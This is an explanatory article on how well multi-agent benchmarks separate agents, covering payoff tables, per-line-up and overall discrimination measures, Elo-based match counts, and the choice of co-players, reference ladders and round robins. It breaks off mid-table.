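# Discriminative power of multi-agent benchmarks: telling close competitors apart and telling strong agents from weak ones

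## What it means for a benchmark to tell agents apart

A multi-agent benchmark scores artificial agents on how well they perform with or against other agents, for example as opponents in a board game, partners in a negotiation, or members of a team that includes a traitor. Its discriminative power is its ability to give different results to agents of different quality. Even a benchmark with rich games provides little information without this power, because nearly every agent gets the same score.

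Multi-agent benchmarks have become a common way to compare language models. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran ten models through 22 games, from the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolves, in which a hidden minority tries to survive the votes of the majority. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes a ten-game suite for continuous testing, since a one-time comparison becomes outdated as models and prompts change. Both convert game results into ratings like those of chess players. These ratings put the models in order, but it is hard to tell from the ratings alone how much of that order reflects real differences in ability.

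### Co-players, slots and the payoff table

Much of the vocabulary for such tests comes from Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (first released in 2014, current version dated 2018). They distinguish the rules of a game from the setting in which someone is tested. For example, if the game is chess, the students of a chess club might take a test in which they play white against the ten best players in Spain, facing each equally often.

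In that example, the students are the evaluated agents, whose quality the benchmark is meant to measure. The ten Spanish masters are co-players, a term that includes both teammates and opponents. White and Black are slots, which are seats or roles in the game. A line-up is the list of co-players in a match and the slots they fill. The testbed consists of the game or games, co-players, slots, scoring and match schedule. In many tournaments the entrants play each other, so every agent is both an evaluated agent and a co-player.

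Matching pennies is small enough to write out in full. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails, round after round, and each sees what the other showed last time. The player in the matcher's slot wins a point when the coins agree and loses a point when they differ. For the player in the other slot it is the reverse. Suppose three evaluated agents take turns as matcher. Always-Heads shows heads whatever happens, Copycat repeats the co-player's previous move, and Coin-Flipper chooses at random. They meet four co-players: Always-Heads, Always-Tails, Alternator (which switches every round) and another Coin-Flipper. Over a long match the average scores per round are these:

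| Evaluated agent | vs Always-Heads | vs Always-Tails | vs Alternator | vs Coin-Flipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Heads | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copycat | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Coin-Flipper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a payoff table, which gives each evaluated agent's expected score with each line-up, meaning the average over endlessly many repetitions. Copycat is the best matcher against Always-Tails, but the worst against Alternator because it is always one step behind. When the co-player is Always-Heads, Copycat ties with Always-Heads as matcher. All agents tie against Coin-Flipper, so a benchmark with only random co-players could not separate any two agents in this game. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo prove that in matching pennies, a bad choice of co-players removes all discrimination, and no choice guarantees a different score for every pair of agents. Scores also depend on the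 slot, since in the other slot Copycat would lose nearly every round to the two constant players it beats as matcher.

To get one number per agent, they take a weighted average of its row:

overall score = Σ w(l) × R(l)

Here R(l) is the agent's expected score with line-up l, and w(l) is the weight the designer gives that line-up. The weights add up to 1. The same averaging extends to several slots and several games. With equal weights, Copycat scores +0.25 and the other two score 0. With all the weight on Alternator, Copycat comes last. In this framework, an agent's quality is therefore always relative to the designer's choice of co-players.

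Real data show the same dependence in a milder form. In the tournament that He and colleagues ran, GPT-4o-mini won 42% of its comparisons with clearly stronger models, 52% with models of about its own strength and 59% with clearly weaker ones. They therefore gave every model a balanced set of opponents. They also checked whether the ratings, which take the opponent's strength into account, still depended on which opponents a model faced. When they recalculated each model's rating from its games against only the top, the middle or the bottom of the table, it moved by just 8 points on average, on a scale where first and last place were 200 points apart. In that pool, most of the dependence came from the opponents' strength, which a rating can correct for. The same correction would not help Copycat, because its trouble with Alternator comes from style rather than strength.

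### Three questions about a difference

People who ask whether a benchmark "separates" two agents may have any of three questions in mind.

Whether two agents have different expected scores depends only on the payoff table, assuming every entry is known exactly. Always-Heads and Copycat have the same expected score against Always-Heads, so telling them apart requires a different testbed rather than more matches against that co-player.

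A finite number of matches may not show a real difference between two agents, because luck affects every observed average. The standard deviation measures how far single results typically fall from their average. In an even match without draws, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it is 0.5. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the observed average, computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. After 100 such matches, the interval extends about ten percentage points to either side of the observed average. For an agent with a true score of 64%, the whole interval will usually be above 50% by then. For an agent with a true score of 51.4%, it usually will not, even though that agent is also stronger than its opponent.

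A benchmark can tell every pair of agents apart without putting the agents in order. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, for example, no agent is best. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo regard a strict order over all agents as an ideal that many games cannot meet.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Playing more matches reduces the effect of luck, but it cannot create a difference that the payoff table lacks, and if the agents beat each other in a cycle, it only confirms the cycle.

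### Fine and coarse discrimination

In the ordinary sense of the words, fine discrimination means telling apart two agents of nearly equal quality, and coarse discrimination means telling apart a clearly strong agent and a clearly weak one. To say how near is "nearly", a common scale helps. The usual one comes from chess, where the physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system that ties a gap in rating to an expected score. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's, Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives Elo's formula in a form equivalent to this:

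expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a win counted as 1 and a draw as one half, an Elo difference of 10 points gives the stronger agent an expected score of about 51.4%, 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives about 91%, or odds of ten to one. Ten points is a fine difference and 400 is a coarse one, but there is no natural boundary between them, so where to draw the line depends on what someone wants to decide.

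The formula is an approximation and has no term for slots. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared it with about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2,000. White scored about four percentage points more than the formula predicts, an advantage worth roughly 35 rating points. This advantage is small compared with a coarse gap but more than three times as large as a 10-point gap, so a schedule that gives one of two close competitors White more often can easily reverse their order.

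The *SocialGym* leaderboard has both large and small gaps between agents. GPT-5-mini is first with a rating of 1122, and Qwen3-1.7B is last with 922. By the formula, GPT-5-mini should win about 76% of comparisons between them. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma3-27B are tied at 1019, and each has an expected score of 51.6% against Qwen3-32B, which is 11 points behind. He et al. found that a random fifth of the episodes gives nearly the same overall ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be identical). This is good evidence that the benchmark can tell strong agents from weak ones, but little evidence that it can separate neighbours in the table, because they can trade places without lowering the correlation much.

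How finely a benchmark must separate agents depends on the decision it informs. Coarse distinctions are mostly enough for screening out weak agents, and for tracking progress over years if the generations of agents are far enough apart. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) introduces a benchmark for tracking progress, a winner-take-all game of persuasion and voting among language models. After 999 games with 49 models, the leader had an estimated skill of 5.64, against 3.10 for the runner-up and 2.86 for the third-place model. The leader's margin over the runner-up is more than ten times the gap between second and third. A reader can judge how far the newest model has moved ahead from the large gap alone, but choosing between the runner-up and the third-place model requires knowing the small gap and its uncertainty.

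Fine discrimination is needed to pick a winner among good entrants, or to tell whether this week's version of an agent is slightly better than last week's. Contests often screen all the entrants first and then rank the best ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest for language-model agents that first scored every entry on a range of scenarios that call for cooperation, then held a tournament among the top six to decide the final ranks. This saves effort, but the cut itself can require fine discrimination, because the sixth and seventh entries may be nearly equal.

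The 2014 paper by Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo distinguishes "fine" from "coarse" discriminating power by how scores are averaged, not by the size of the gap in quality between agents. Its fine discriminating power, called per-line-up discriminating power (FD) from here on, is the difference between two agents' scores in each line-up, averaged over line-ups. Its coarse discriminating power, called overall discriminating power (CD) from here on, is the difference between two agents' scores after each agent's scores are averaged over all line-ups. In the matching-pennies table, Always-Heads and Coin-Flipper both average zero, so CD between them is zero. Their scores differ by one point against each of the two constant players, so FD is nonzero.

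### Discrimination, reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test would give the same scores or ranking. He and colleagues estimated it by splitting their episodes randomly into halves, ranking the models on each half, and correlating the two rankings, with a correction for the smaller amount of data in each half. The estimate was 0.97 for all 18 competitive games together, but 0.55 for the two games of alliance and persuasion, which supplied only 6% of the episodes.

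Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use the word more broadly, to mean closeness to the true value. Their test error is the mean of (measured score − true score)², which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Repeating a test reveals only the variance. For example, if a tournament always puts the same agent in the weaker slot, every repeat will have the same bias.

Two scoring methods can be about equally reliable yet differ in how well they tell people apart. *Questionnaire discrimination* (Hankins, 2007) scored 14,761 people's answers to a twelve-question mental-health form in two ways. Each question had four possible replies, which one method scored as 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the other as 0, 0, 1 and 1. On a standard index of reliability, the methods scored 0.88 and 0.89. But Ferguson's delta, which divides the number of differences between people that appear in the scores by the largest number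 possible, was 0.96 for the first method and 0.73 for the second. Under the second method, 54% of the sample had the lowest possible score. This is a floor effect, a loss of information when a large share of those tested score at the bottom; a ceiling effect is the same loss at the top.

Terluin, Knol and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding Ferguson's δ*, objected to treating discrimination as a property separate from reliability and validity. Their objection is fair, at least for Ferguson's delta. Hankins (2008), in *Discrimination and reliability*, defended a definition by which an instrument discriminates between two people if they score differently, but luck can also make their scores differ. If everyone answered twelve yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, delta would be about 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Luck often decides a single match in a game, so unequal scores show that a benchmark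 tells agents apart only if the differences recur when the matches are replayed.

Validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, is a separate matter again. *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes two ways a test can fail to be valid. It can be too narrow, like a single maze that a specialised program can solve even though it can solve no other, or its results can depend on abilities it isn't meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on benchmarks for language models, lists discriminant validity as one form of validity. Despite its name, this concerns whether results correlate only with those of tests for similar abilities, not whether a benchmark separates agents. *SocialGym*'s overall ratings, for example, correlate at 0.89 and 0.83 with two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but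 also at 0.79 with a test of general knowledge and reasoning. These figures are rough because they come from ten models, but they leave open how much of the spread in ratings is due to social skill and how much to general ability.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) documents a NeurIPS 2025 competition that included Secret Mafia, a six-player game of deception and deduction. Among the smaller models, the final ratings were well apart, at 27.2 for the winner and 12.5 for fourth place, each with an uncertainty of about 2.8. The winner made an invalid move in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent did so in 129 of them, and 61 games ended because an opponent's error forfeited the match. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal eight to twelve, so many were over before much deception or deduction could take place. The ratings therefore separated the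 agents largely by their ability to follow the rules while others failed. In Colonel Blotto, a game in the same competition about dividing troops among battlefields, the top three agents played 446 games without causing a forfeit, so their ranking there is much better evidence of strategic skill.

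## Computing discrimination from a table of results

Per-line-up discriminating power (FD) and overall discriminating power (CD) both reduce a payoff table to a single number. FD compares two agents within each line-up and then averages over line-ups, while CD averages first and then compares. Because of this difference in order, the two measures can give results at opposite ends of the scale for the same table.

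### The definitions, step by step

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo build each measure in stages, first for two agents in one slot, then for all pairs of agents, then for all slots. They start with a divergence function, Δ(a, b), which measures how far apart two scores are. They leave the choice of function open. Two natural candidates are the absolute difference, |a − b|, and the "same or different" divergence, which is 0 if the scores are equal and 1 otherwise.

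For two evaluated agents A and B in the same slot, the measures are:

FD(A, B) = Σ w(l) × Δ(R_A(l), R_B(l))

CD(A, B) = Δ(Σ w(l) × R_A(l), Σ w(l) × R_B(l))

R_A(l) and R_B(l) are the two agents' expected scores with line-up l, weighted by w(l) as before. The two sums inside CD are the agents' overall scores in that slot.

The second stage takes a weighted average over all pairs of different agents. Each pair's weight is the product of the two agents' weights, rescaled so that the pair weights add up to 1. If all agents have equal weight, this is the plain average over pairs. The third stage takes a weighted average of the result over slots.

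The matching-pennies table from the previous section is enough for a complete calculation. With the absolute difference and equal weights throughout, the matcher's slot gives these values:

| Pair | Difference against each co-player | FD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Heads and Copycat | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always-Heads and Coin-Flipper | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Copycat and Coin-Flipper | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
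| Average over pairs | | 0.67 | 0.17 |

None of the four co-players reacts to the other player's actions, so every score changes sign in the other slot. The absolute differences stay the same, so the averages over both slots are still 0.67 and 0.17.

CD is 0.17 even though each of the three agents averages exactly 0 over both slots, so a leaderboard built on those averages would show a three-way tie. CD is above zero because its definition compares the agents slot by slot and only then averages over slots. A designer who publishes one score per agent, averaged over slots, should therefore average first and apply Δ to the averaged scores. The definitions cover a single game, so anyone who extends them to a suite of games also has to decide whether to compare agents before or after averaging over the games.

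### What the two values tell a designer

Suppose a testbed has two equally weighted co-players and scores that run from 0 to 1:

| Agent | vs first co-player | vs second co-player | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B differ by 1 point against each co-player, so their FD, computed with the absolute difference, is 1. Their overall scores are equal, so their CD is 0. C and D differ by 0.1 against each co-player and by 0.1 overall, so their FD and CD are both 0.1.

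The testbed detects a large difference between A and B, but the overall score hides it. The designer can publish the scores against each co-player separately or reconsider the weights. If the first co-player has weight w, A's overall score is w and B's is 1 − w, so CD is |2w − 1|, while FD is 1 for any w. A leads by 0.2 at w = 0.6, and B leads by the same amount at w = 0.4. Because the weights decide the winner, the designer needs to justify them with information from outside the table, such as which co-players the agents will mostly meet in use.

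C leads D by 0.1 under any weights, so this lead is a better basis for a ranking than the much larger difference between A and B.

When analysing particular games, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo calculated only FD because they considered the two properties similar. The example of A and B is a reason for caution, because the final scores may be tied even when FD is high and the line-ups separate the agents.

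### Why CD cannot exceed FD, and when it can

With the absolute difference, CD is never larger than FD. To see this, write d(l) for A's score minus B's score with line-up l. Then:

FD = Σ w(l) × |d(l)|

CD = |Σ w(l) × d(l)|

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality). Since no weight is negative, |w(l) × d(l)| equals w(l) × |d(l)|, and so CD ≤ FD. This holds for every pair in every slot, so it also holds after averaging over pairs and slots. If the weights add up to 1, both quantities are averages on the same scale as the scores.

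Let P be the weighted total of A's leads over the line-ups where A is ahead, and N the weighted total of B's leads where B is ahead. FD is P + N and CD is |P − N|, so FD exceeds CD by twice the smaller of P and N. Half the gap is therefore the advantage that the overall loser holds in some line-ups, which cancels out in the average. C is ahead of D against both co-players, so nothing cancels and the two measures agree. Copycat beats Always-Heads overall, but Always-Heads does better by one point against Alternator, which has a weight of a quarter. Twice 0.25 is 0.5, the difference between their FD of 0.75 and their CD of 0.25.

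The same inequality holds for the squared difference if the weights add up to 1, because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares.

The "same or different" divergence does not satisfy it. For example, two agents might both score 0.5 in each of ten equally weighted line-ups, except that one of them scores 0.6 in the tenth. They differ in one line-up of ten, so FD is 0.1. Their overall scores, 0.50 and 0.51, also differ, so CD is 1. With the absolute difference, both measures would be 0.01. Under "same or different", average CD also exceeds average FD in the matching-pennies table (0.67 versus 0.58). Published FD or CD values are therefore hard to interpret without the divergence function used.

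### Choosing the divergence function

"Same or different" has the advantage that FD becomes a share: the proportion of comparisons in which two agents score differently. It also runs from 0 to 1, the range that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo list for both measures. In their framework scores run from −1 to 1, so the absolute difference can reach 2, and a designer who wants the same range has to halve it. They used "same or different" in their own analysis of games. (Their appendix words it the wrong way round, as 1 for equal scores, but their calculations use 1 for different scores.)

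The drawback is that CD counts a gap of 0.001 as much as a gap of 0.9. A testbed where no two agents score the same would get a perfect CD, even if the scores differ only in the third decimal place.

One remedy is to ignore gaps below a threshold, as two recent audits of language-model benchmarks do. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts two models as different only if their scores differ by more than 0.02. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 2% of the difference between the highest and lowest observed scores. Most of the benchmarks these audits cover test each model alone, but the formulas also apply to games.

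The fixed threshold is easier to interpret. For an agent that wins about half its matches, a change of 0.02 in expected score corresponds to about 14 Elo points. The relative threshold shrinks as scores bunch together. If all models score within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale, a gap of just over 0.2 points passes. Zhu et al. had results from only four models on HumanEval, a programming test. Every pair passed the threshold, but the middle 80% of the scores spanned only 12 points. On Tau2-bench-Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, 78% of pairs passed, and the span was 64 points. Zhu et al. sensibly report the span alongside the share of pairs.

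A threshold does not restore the inequality between CD and FD. If two agents differ by 0.3 in one line-up of ten and tie in the rest, their overall scores differ by 0.03. With a threshold of 0.02, FD is 0.1 and CD is 1, as before. Thresholds can also make ties inconsistent. If three agents score 0.500, 0.515 and 0.530, the same threshold counts the first and second as tied and the second and third as tied, but the first and third as different.

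The absolute difference avoids these problems because it gives large gaps more weight than small ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, base a "discriminability index" on the Gini mean difference, which is the average absolute difference over all pairs. For a game with one slot and equally weighted agents, this is the same as CD. Three models scored 35%, 49% and 94% on one of their proof-writing tasks, and the same models scored 87.6%, 91.5% and 91% on MATH 500, an older set of mathematics problems. The average difference between pairs works out at 39.3 points for the proof-writing task and 2.6 for MATH 500, so the newer task spreads these models out far more.

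However, with three agents this average is two thirds of the distance between the best and the worst, wherever the middle agent falls. Scores of 35%, 93% and 94% would also give 39.3 points, although the top two would be nearly tied. In larger pools the average is highest when half the agents have the maximum score and the other half the minimum. A designer who tunes a testbed to raise the average absolute difference may therefore end up with two groups of agents and no separation within either group.

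Some measures express the spread of scores relative to their mean. *Cetvel* (2025), a benchmark for Turkish, uses the Gini coefficient, which is the average absolute difference between scores divided by twice their mean. The coefficient was 0.490 for correcting grammatical errors and 0.039 for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Qian and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the scores by their mean. With either measure, a gap of five points counts for more on a hard test, where the mean is low, than on an easy one.

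The Gini coefficient works poorly for many games because it divides by the mean score. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the mean can be zero or negative. In the matching-pennies example, the mean over both slots is zero, so the coefficient is undefined. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also mention the relative absolute difference, |a − b| / (|a| + |b|), but it gives 1 for scores of +0.001 and −0.001, the same as for +1 and −1. For games scored from −1 to 1, the absolute difference is usually a better default, along with a thresholded count to reveal clumps of similar scores.

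### Recovering fine and coarse discrimination

Despite their names in the 2014 paper, neither measure singles out close or distant competitors. If one agent scores 0.9 against both co-players and another scores 0.1 against both, FD and CD are both 0.8. For the close competitors C and D, both measures are 0.1. FD is highest for A and B, whose overall scores are equal. The two measures differ only in whether opposite leads cancel, which depends on the agents' styles, not on how far apart they are in quality.

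Averaging over a pool of agents makes it even harder to see how well a testbed separates close competitors. Ten agents form 45 pairs, of which nine are neighbours in the ranking. If the agents' scores are evenly spaced, those nine pairs contribute only about 5% of the total absolute difference, so a testbed could lose nearly all its ability to separate neighbours with little change in the average.

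To measure separately how well a benchmark tells close competitors apart and how well it tells strong agents from weak ones, a designer can sort the pairs of agents by their gap in quality and then compute the measures separately for small and large gaps. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) uses a related idea in its definition of discriminability, which covers only pairs that differ by more than a chosen distance r. This distance should be the smallest change worth detecting, and a smaller r makes the definition stricter. The paper measures distance between the items that developers submit, for example as the number of edits to a prompt. For agents, the natural distance is the gap in quality, and a designer might treat pairs less than 25 Elo points apart as close and pairs more than 200 points apart as distant.

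Suppose outside evidence says that a pool has two strong agents of nearly equal quality and two weak agents of nearly equal quality. Two testbeds give them these overall scores:

| | Strong agents | Weak agents | CD, all pairs | CD, close pairs | CD, distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First testbed | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Second testbed | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

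The testbeds look equally good on average over all six pairs, but the first is slightly better for screening out weak agents and useless for choosing between the two strong ones. Computing FD in the same two bands would also show whether a close pair that ties overall plays alike or consists of two specialists like A and B.

The gaps in quality between agents have to be measured outside the testbed. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because any pair that the testbed fails to separate would count as close, and the testbed would seem to have no trouble with distant pairs. Zhu and colleagues deal with a similar circularity by estimating each model's strength mainly from its win rate against other models on all benchmarks except the one under examination, counting a tie as half a win. They use these estimates to judge a benchmark's difficulty and adoption, but the same method would also work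 for sorting pairs of agents into close and distant ones for each game in a suite, using ratings from the other games.

This works only to the extent that the games call for similar abilities. Two agents that are close in every other game may be far apart in a game of bluffing, and that difference would reflect their ability to bluff rather than unusually fine discrimination by the game. Errors in the ratings also put some pairs in the wrong band, so it helps to leave a wide gap between "close" and "distant" and drop the pairs that fall in it.

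Within a band, the average can still hide pairs with no separation. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* uses a low quantile of the separations instead. With the 10% quantile, for example, at least 90% of the pairs are at least that far apart. This is more informative than the average for a benchmark meant to pick winners, because one widely separated pair cannot make up for several tied ones.

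### Noise and order

The definitions all use exact expected scores. In a table of observed averages, luck tends to inflate the measures when the true differences are small, because an absolute difference cannot be negative. Suppose two identical agents each play ten matches against each of ten co-players, with an even chance of winning every match. The true FD and CD are both 0, but with the absolute difference, the estimates will average about 0.18 for FD and 0.06 for CD. The FD estimate is worse because each comparison within a line-up uses only ten matches per agent, while the overall scores use a hundred. Small samples can therefore make agents look like specialists when they are not.

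"Same or different" does much worse on the same data. Two observed averages are seldom exactly equal, so the estimates for these identical agents will average about 0.82 for FD and 0.94 for CD. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that a property can hold under the exact definition but differ significantly in a finite test. A threshold of 0.02 would barely help here, since luck alone often produces larger gaps. A threshold suited to the data would have to depend on the number of matches, unlike the two fixed rules above.

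The measures also don't show which agents are ahead. Replacing every score in a 0-to-1 table with 1 minus that score would put the worst agent first but leave FD and CD unchanged, under both the absolute difference and "same or different". Qian and colleagues checked order separately, by counting how often a smaller model correctly answered a question that a larger model of the same family got wrong. Of their 15 benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, ranked fourth on their discriminability score but fourteenth on this check. The check is rough, because larger models are not better at everything and single answers can be lucky, but it suggests that a benchmark can spread models out well even if many of its questions don't put them in the expected order.

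Agents that beat each other in a cycle cannot be ranked by strength. Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each faces all three as co-players and scores 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Every pair then has an FD of 1.33 out of a possible 2, but a CD of 0. Three identical agents would also have a CD of 0 for every pair, so Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use separate grading properties to measure whether agents can be put in order.

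## Choosing the other players

FD and CD depend on both the game and the co-players, so the same game can separate agents well with one set of co-players and not at all with another. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo used the "same or different" divergence to analyse how much the choice of co-players can change FD in five games.

### How co-players create and remove differences

The conclusions are the same for matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma and a predator-prey game. FD can range from 0 to 1, depending on the evaluated agents and the co-players. In each game, some choice of co-players makes FD 0 whichever agents are evaluated, and no choice guarantees that every pair of agents will score differently.

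In matching pennies, Coin-Flipper alone forces FD to 0 because every agent ties against it. Stronger opposition would not help, because Coin-Flipper is already as strong as a player can be in the sense that no opponent can gain anything from it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to cooperate with or blame the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, two cooperators get a third of a point each and two blamers lose a third each. If only one blames, the blamer gets 1 and the cooperator −1. A co-player can give every evaluated agent the same score by tracking the agent's running total. It cooperates when the total is below zero, which adds at least a third of a point, and blames when the total is above zero, which takes away at least a third. The total stays within one point of zero, so the average per round approaches zero as the match goes on. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo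 call this result a conjecture, although the limit on the running total seems to prove it.

Their predator-prey game has three predators chasing one prey around a four-by-four grid for six moves. They proved that a bad choice of co-players removes all discrimination here too. They also noticed that predators that coordinate adequately always catch the prey, so scores stop changing above a certain level of ability. They made only informal estimates for Pac-Man and RoboCup Soccer, a football competition for robots. In Pac-Man, for example, they expect highly capable ghosts to make any player's efforts useless.

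The finding that no co-players can separate every pair is weaker than it sounds, because the proof for matching pennies uses two copies of a player that always shows tails, and no test should tell identical players apart. The more useful warning is that co-players can't separate agents that differ only in situations those co-players never create. Suppose an agent called Sleeper shows tails until its co-player plays heads, heads, tails, then switches to heads permanently. Always-Heads, Always-Tails and Alternator never produce that sequence, and every agent averages zero against Coin-Flipper, so none of these four co-players can tell Sleeper from Always-Tails. A fifth co-player that repeats heads, heads, tails separates them easily. In the matcher's slot against it, Always-Tails averages −1/3 and Sleeper averages +1/3 in the long run.

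### Opponents that are too strong or too weak

Even if two agents have different expected scores, a badly matched opponent can make the difference too small to see. The Elo formula shows how quickly this happens. The table compares two agents, rated 1500 and 1600, against four possible opponents:

| Opponent's rating | Score of the 1500 agent | Score of the 1600 agent | Matches needed, relative to the first row |
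|---|---|---|---|
| 1550 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 1 |
| 1750 | 19.2% | 29.7% | 1.4 |
| 1950 | 7.0% | 11.8% | 3.1 |
| 2300 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 20 |

The last column follows from the variance of the results. If there are no draws, a single match has variance p(1 − p), where p is the agent's expected score. To make the gap between two agents stand out equally clearly from luck, the number of matches must be proportional to

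[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The variance divided by the squared gap between the agents' scores is 0.490 / 0.143², or about 24, for the opponent rated 1550, and 0.0270 / 0.00757², or about 470, for the opponent rated 2300. The gap is 19 times smaller against the stronger opponent, which alone would multiply the number of matches needed by more than 350. But the variance is also 18 times smaller, because nearly every match ends the same way, so the number needed is only about twenty times as large.

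A weak opponent makes the two agents just as hard to tell apart. Against an opponent rated 800, they score 98.3% and 99.0%, and separating them also takes about twenty times as many matches.

An overly strong opponent does much less harm when the goal is to tell strong agents from weak ones. Against the opponent rated 2300, an agent rated 1900 scores 9.1% and the agent rated 1500 scores 1.0%. Telling these two apart takes about 40% fewer matches than telling the 1500 and 1600 agents apart with the ideal opponent. One expert opponent may therefore be good enough for screening, even if nearly useless for choosing between close competitors.

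If the opponent is so strong that some agents never score, even screening breaks down. This happened to Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, who trained more than 1,300 agents to play Connect Four with AlphaZero, a method by which a program learns a game from playing against itself. As a check, they calculated ratings only from matches against a solver, a program that plays Connect Four perfectly. Several agents never won a match and received a rating of minus infinity. The reason is clear when the Elo formula is turned around to give the rating gap d for an observed score s:

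d = −400 × log₁₀(1/s − 1)

As s approaches zero, d falls without limit, so all the agents that never scored share the same useless rating, however much they differ in strength. The weakest agent with a finite rating was almost 1,200 points below the solver, which corresponds to about one win in a thousand matches. At that level, a second win in the same thousand matches would raise the rating by about 120 points.

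### A ladder of reference players

Neumann and Gros solved this problem with a ladder of opponents between random and perfect play. Their solver gives every legal move a value, based on how soon either side can force a win after it. Each player on the ladder picks its moves at random but favours those with higher values, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly. At a temperature of zero the player always makes the best move, and at very high temperatures it chooses all legal moves with equal probability. The ladder covered the whole range of the trained agents, including those that had never beaten the solver.

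We can use the table above to estimate how many rungs a ladder needs. An opponent 200 points away from the agents' own level requires only 1.4 times as many matches as one at that level. With rungs 400 points apart, every agent within the ladder's range is within 200 points of some rung, and four rungs cover a range of 1,200 points. But if every agent plays every rung equally often, most matches will be against distant opponents. Fewer matches are needed if each agent is first placed roughly with a few matches and then plays mainly against the nearest rungs.

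A fixed ladder makes results comparable over time, because an agent tested next year can face the same opponents. Its main weakness is a lack of variety. All the players on the Connect Four ladder are versions of the same solver, and Neumann and Gros thought its ratings were probably less accurate than ratings from matches among the trained agents. Playing strength grew with neural network size at almost the same rate under both methods. This supports using the ladder to study broad trends, but it doesn't show that the ladder would put two close competitors in the right order. A player that mixes perfect moves with random blunders also loses in different ways from a real beginner, so an agent's score against it may be a poor guide to how the agent would do against beginners.

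Most games have no perfect solver, so the top rung is the best player available when the designer builds the ladder. Later agents may beat it almost every time, and their scores would then be too similar to show which of them is stronger. If the rungs are commercial language models, a company can also change or withdraw one.

### Round robins among the evaluated agents

In a round robin, every agent plays every other agent, so the designer needs no outside players and each match gives information about two agents. If the agents are similar in strength, playing each other also helps reveal small differences between them.

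A field of mixed strength is less suitable for telling close competitors apart, because the leaders play many matches against much weaker opponents and score close to the maximum. This happened in the Secret Mafia contest, where opponents' mistakes decided many games. Removing weak entrants first, as in the Concordia contest, helps.

The larger problem is that the results depend on which agents enter. Neumann and Gros point out that if all the players use a restricted set of strategies, their ratings may not predict how they would do against players with other strategies. The rating scale can also shift when agents join or leave, which makes ratings from different years hard to compare. Duplicate entries can distort some rating methods. In games with voting, such as *Agent Island*, language models may favour models from their own provider.

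The *SocialGym* results suggest how large these effects are for language models. When He and colleagues recalculated the scores using only games against strong, middling or weak opponents, the scores shifted by an average of 8 points. That is nearly as large as GPT-4o-mini's 11-point lead over Qwen3-32B, so a change of opponents could plausibly reverse their order. Some of the shift must be luck, since each recalculation used only part of the games, but luck is just as much of a problem when comparing adjacent models in the table.

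Those subsets also differed in the opponents' strength rather than their style. Models with similar training could share a weakness that none of them exploits, and splitting them by strength would not reveal it.

### A pool with deliberately weak players

Repeated rock-paper-scissors shows why it can help to include bad players in a pool. An agent that chooses at random in every round has an expected score of zero against any opponent, so a pool made up only of such agents could not separate strong players from weak ones. Differences in skill appear in the scores only when some co-players have habits that a good player can detect and exploit.

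*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark built from 43 programs, or bots, that played in tournaments in the early 2000s. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and a bot gains one point for each round it wins and loses one for each round it loses. Some bots are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and another that picks its moves from the digits of pi. The best bots predict the opponent's next move in several ways and act on the method that has worked best so far.

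The benchmark measures two things separately. Population return is an agent's average score per match against a bot drawn at random from the pool. Within-population exploitability is the average score of the bot that does best against the agent, so a low value is good. Lanctot and colleagues subtract the second from the first to get an aggregate score. These are the results for five players:

| Player | Population return | Exploitability | Aggregate score |
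|---|---|---|---|
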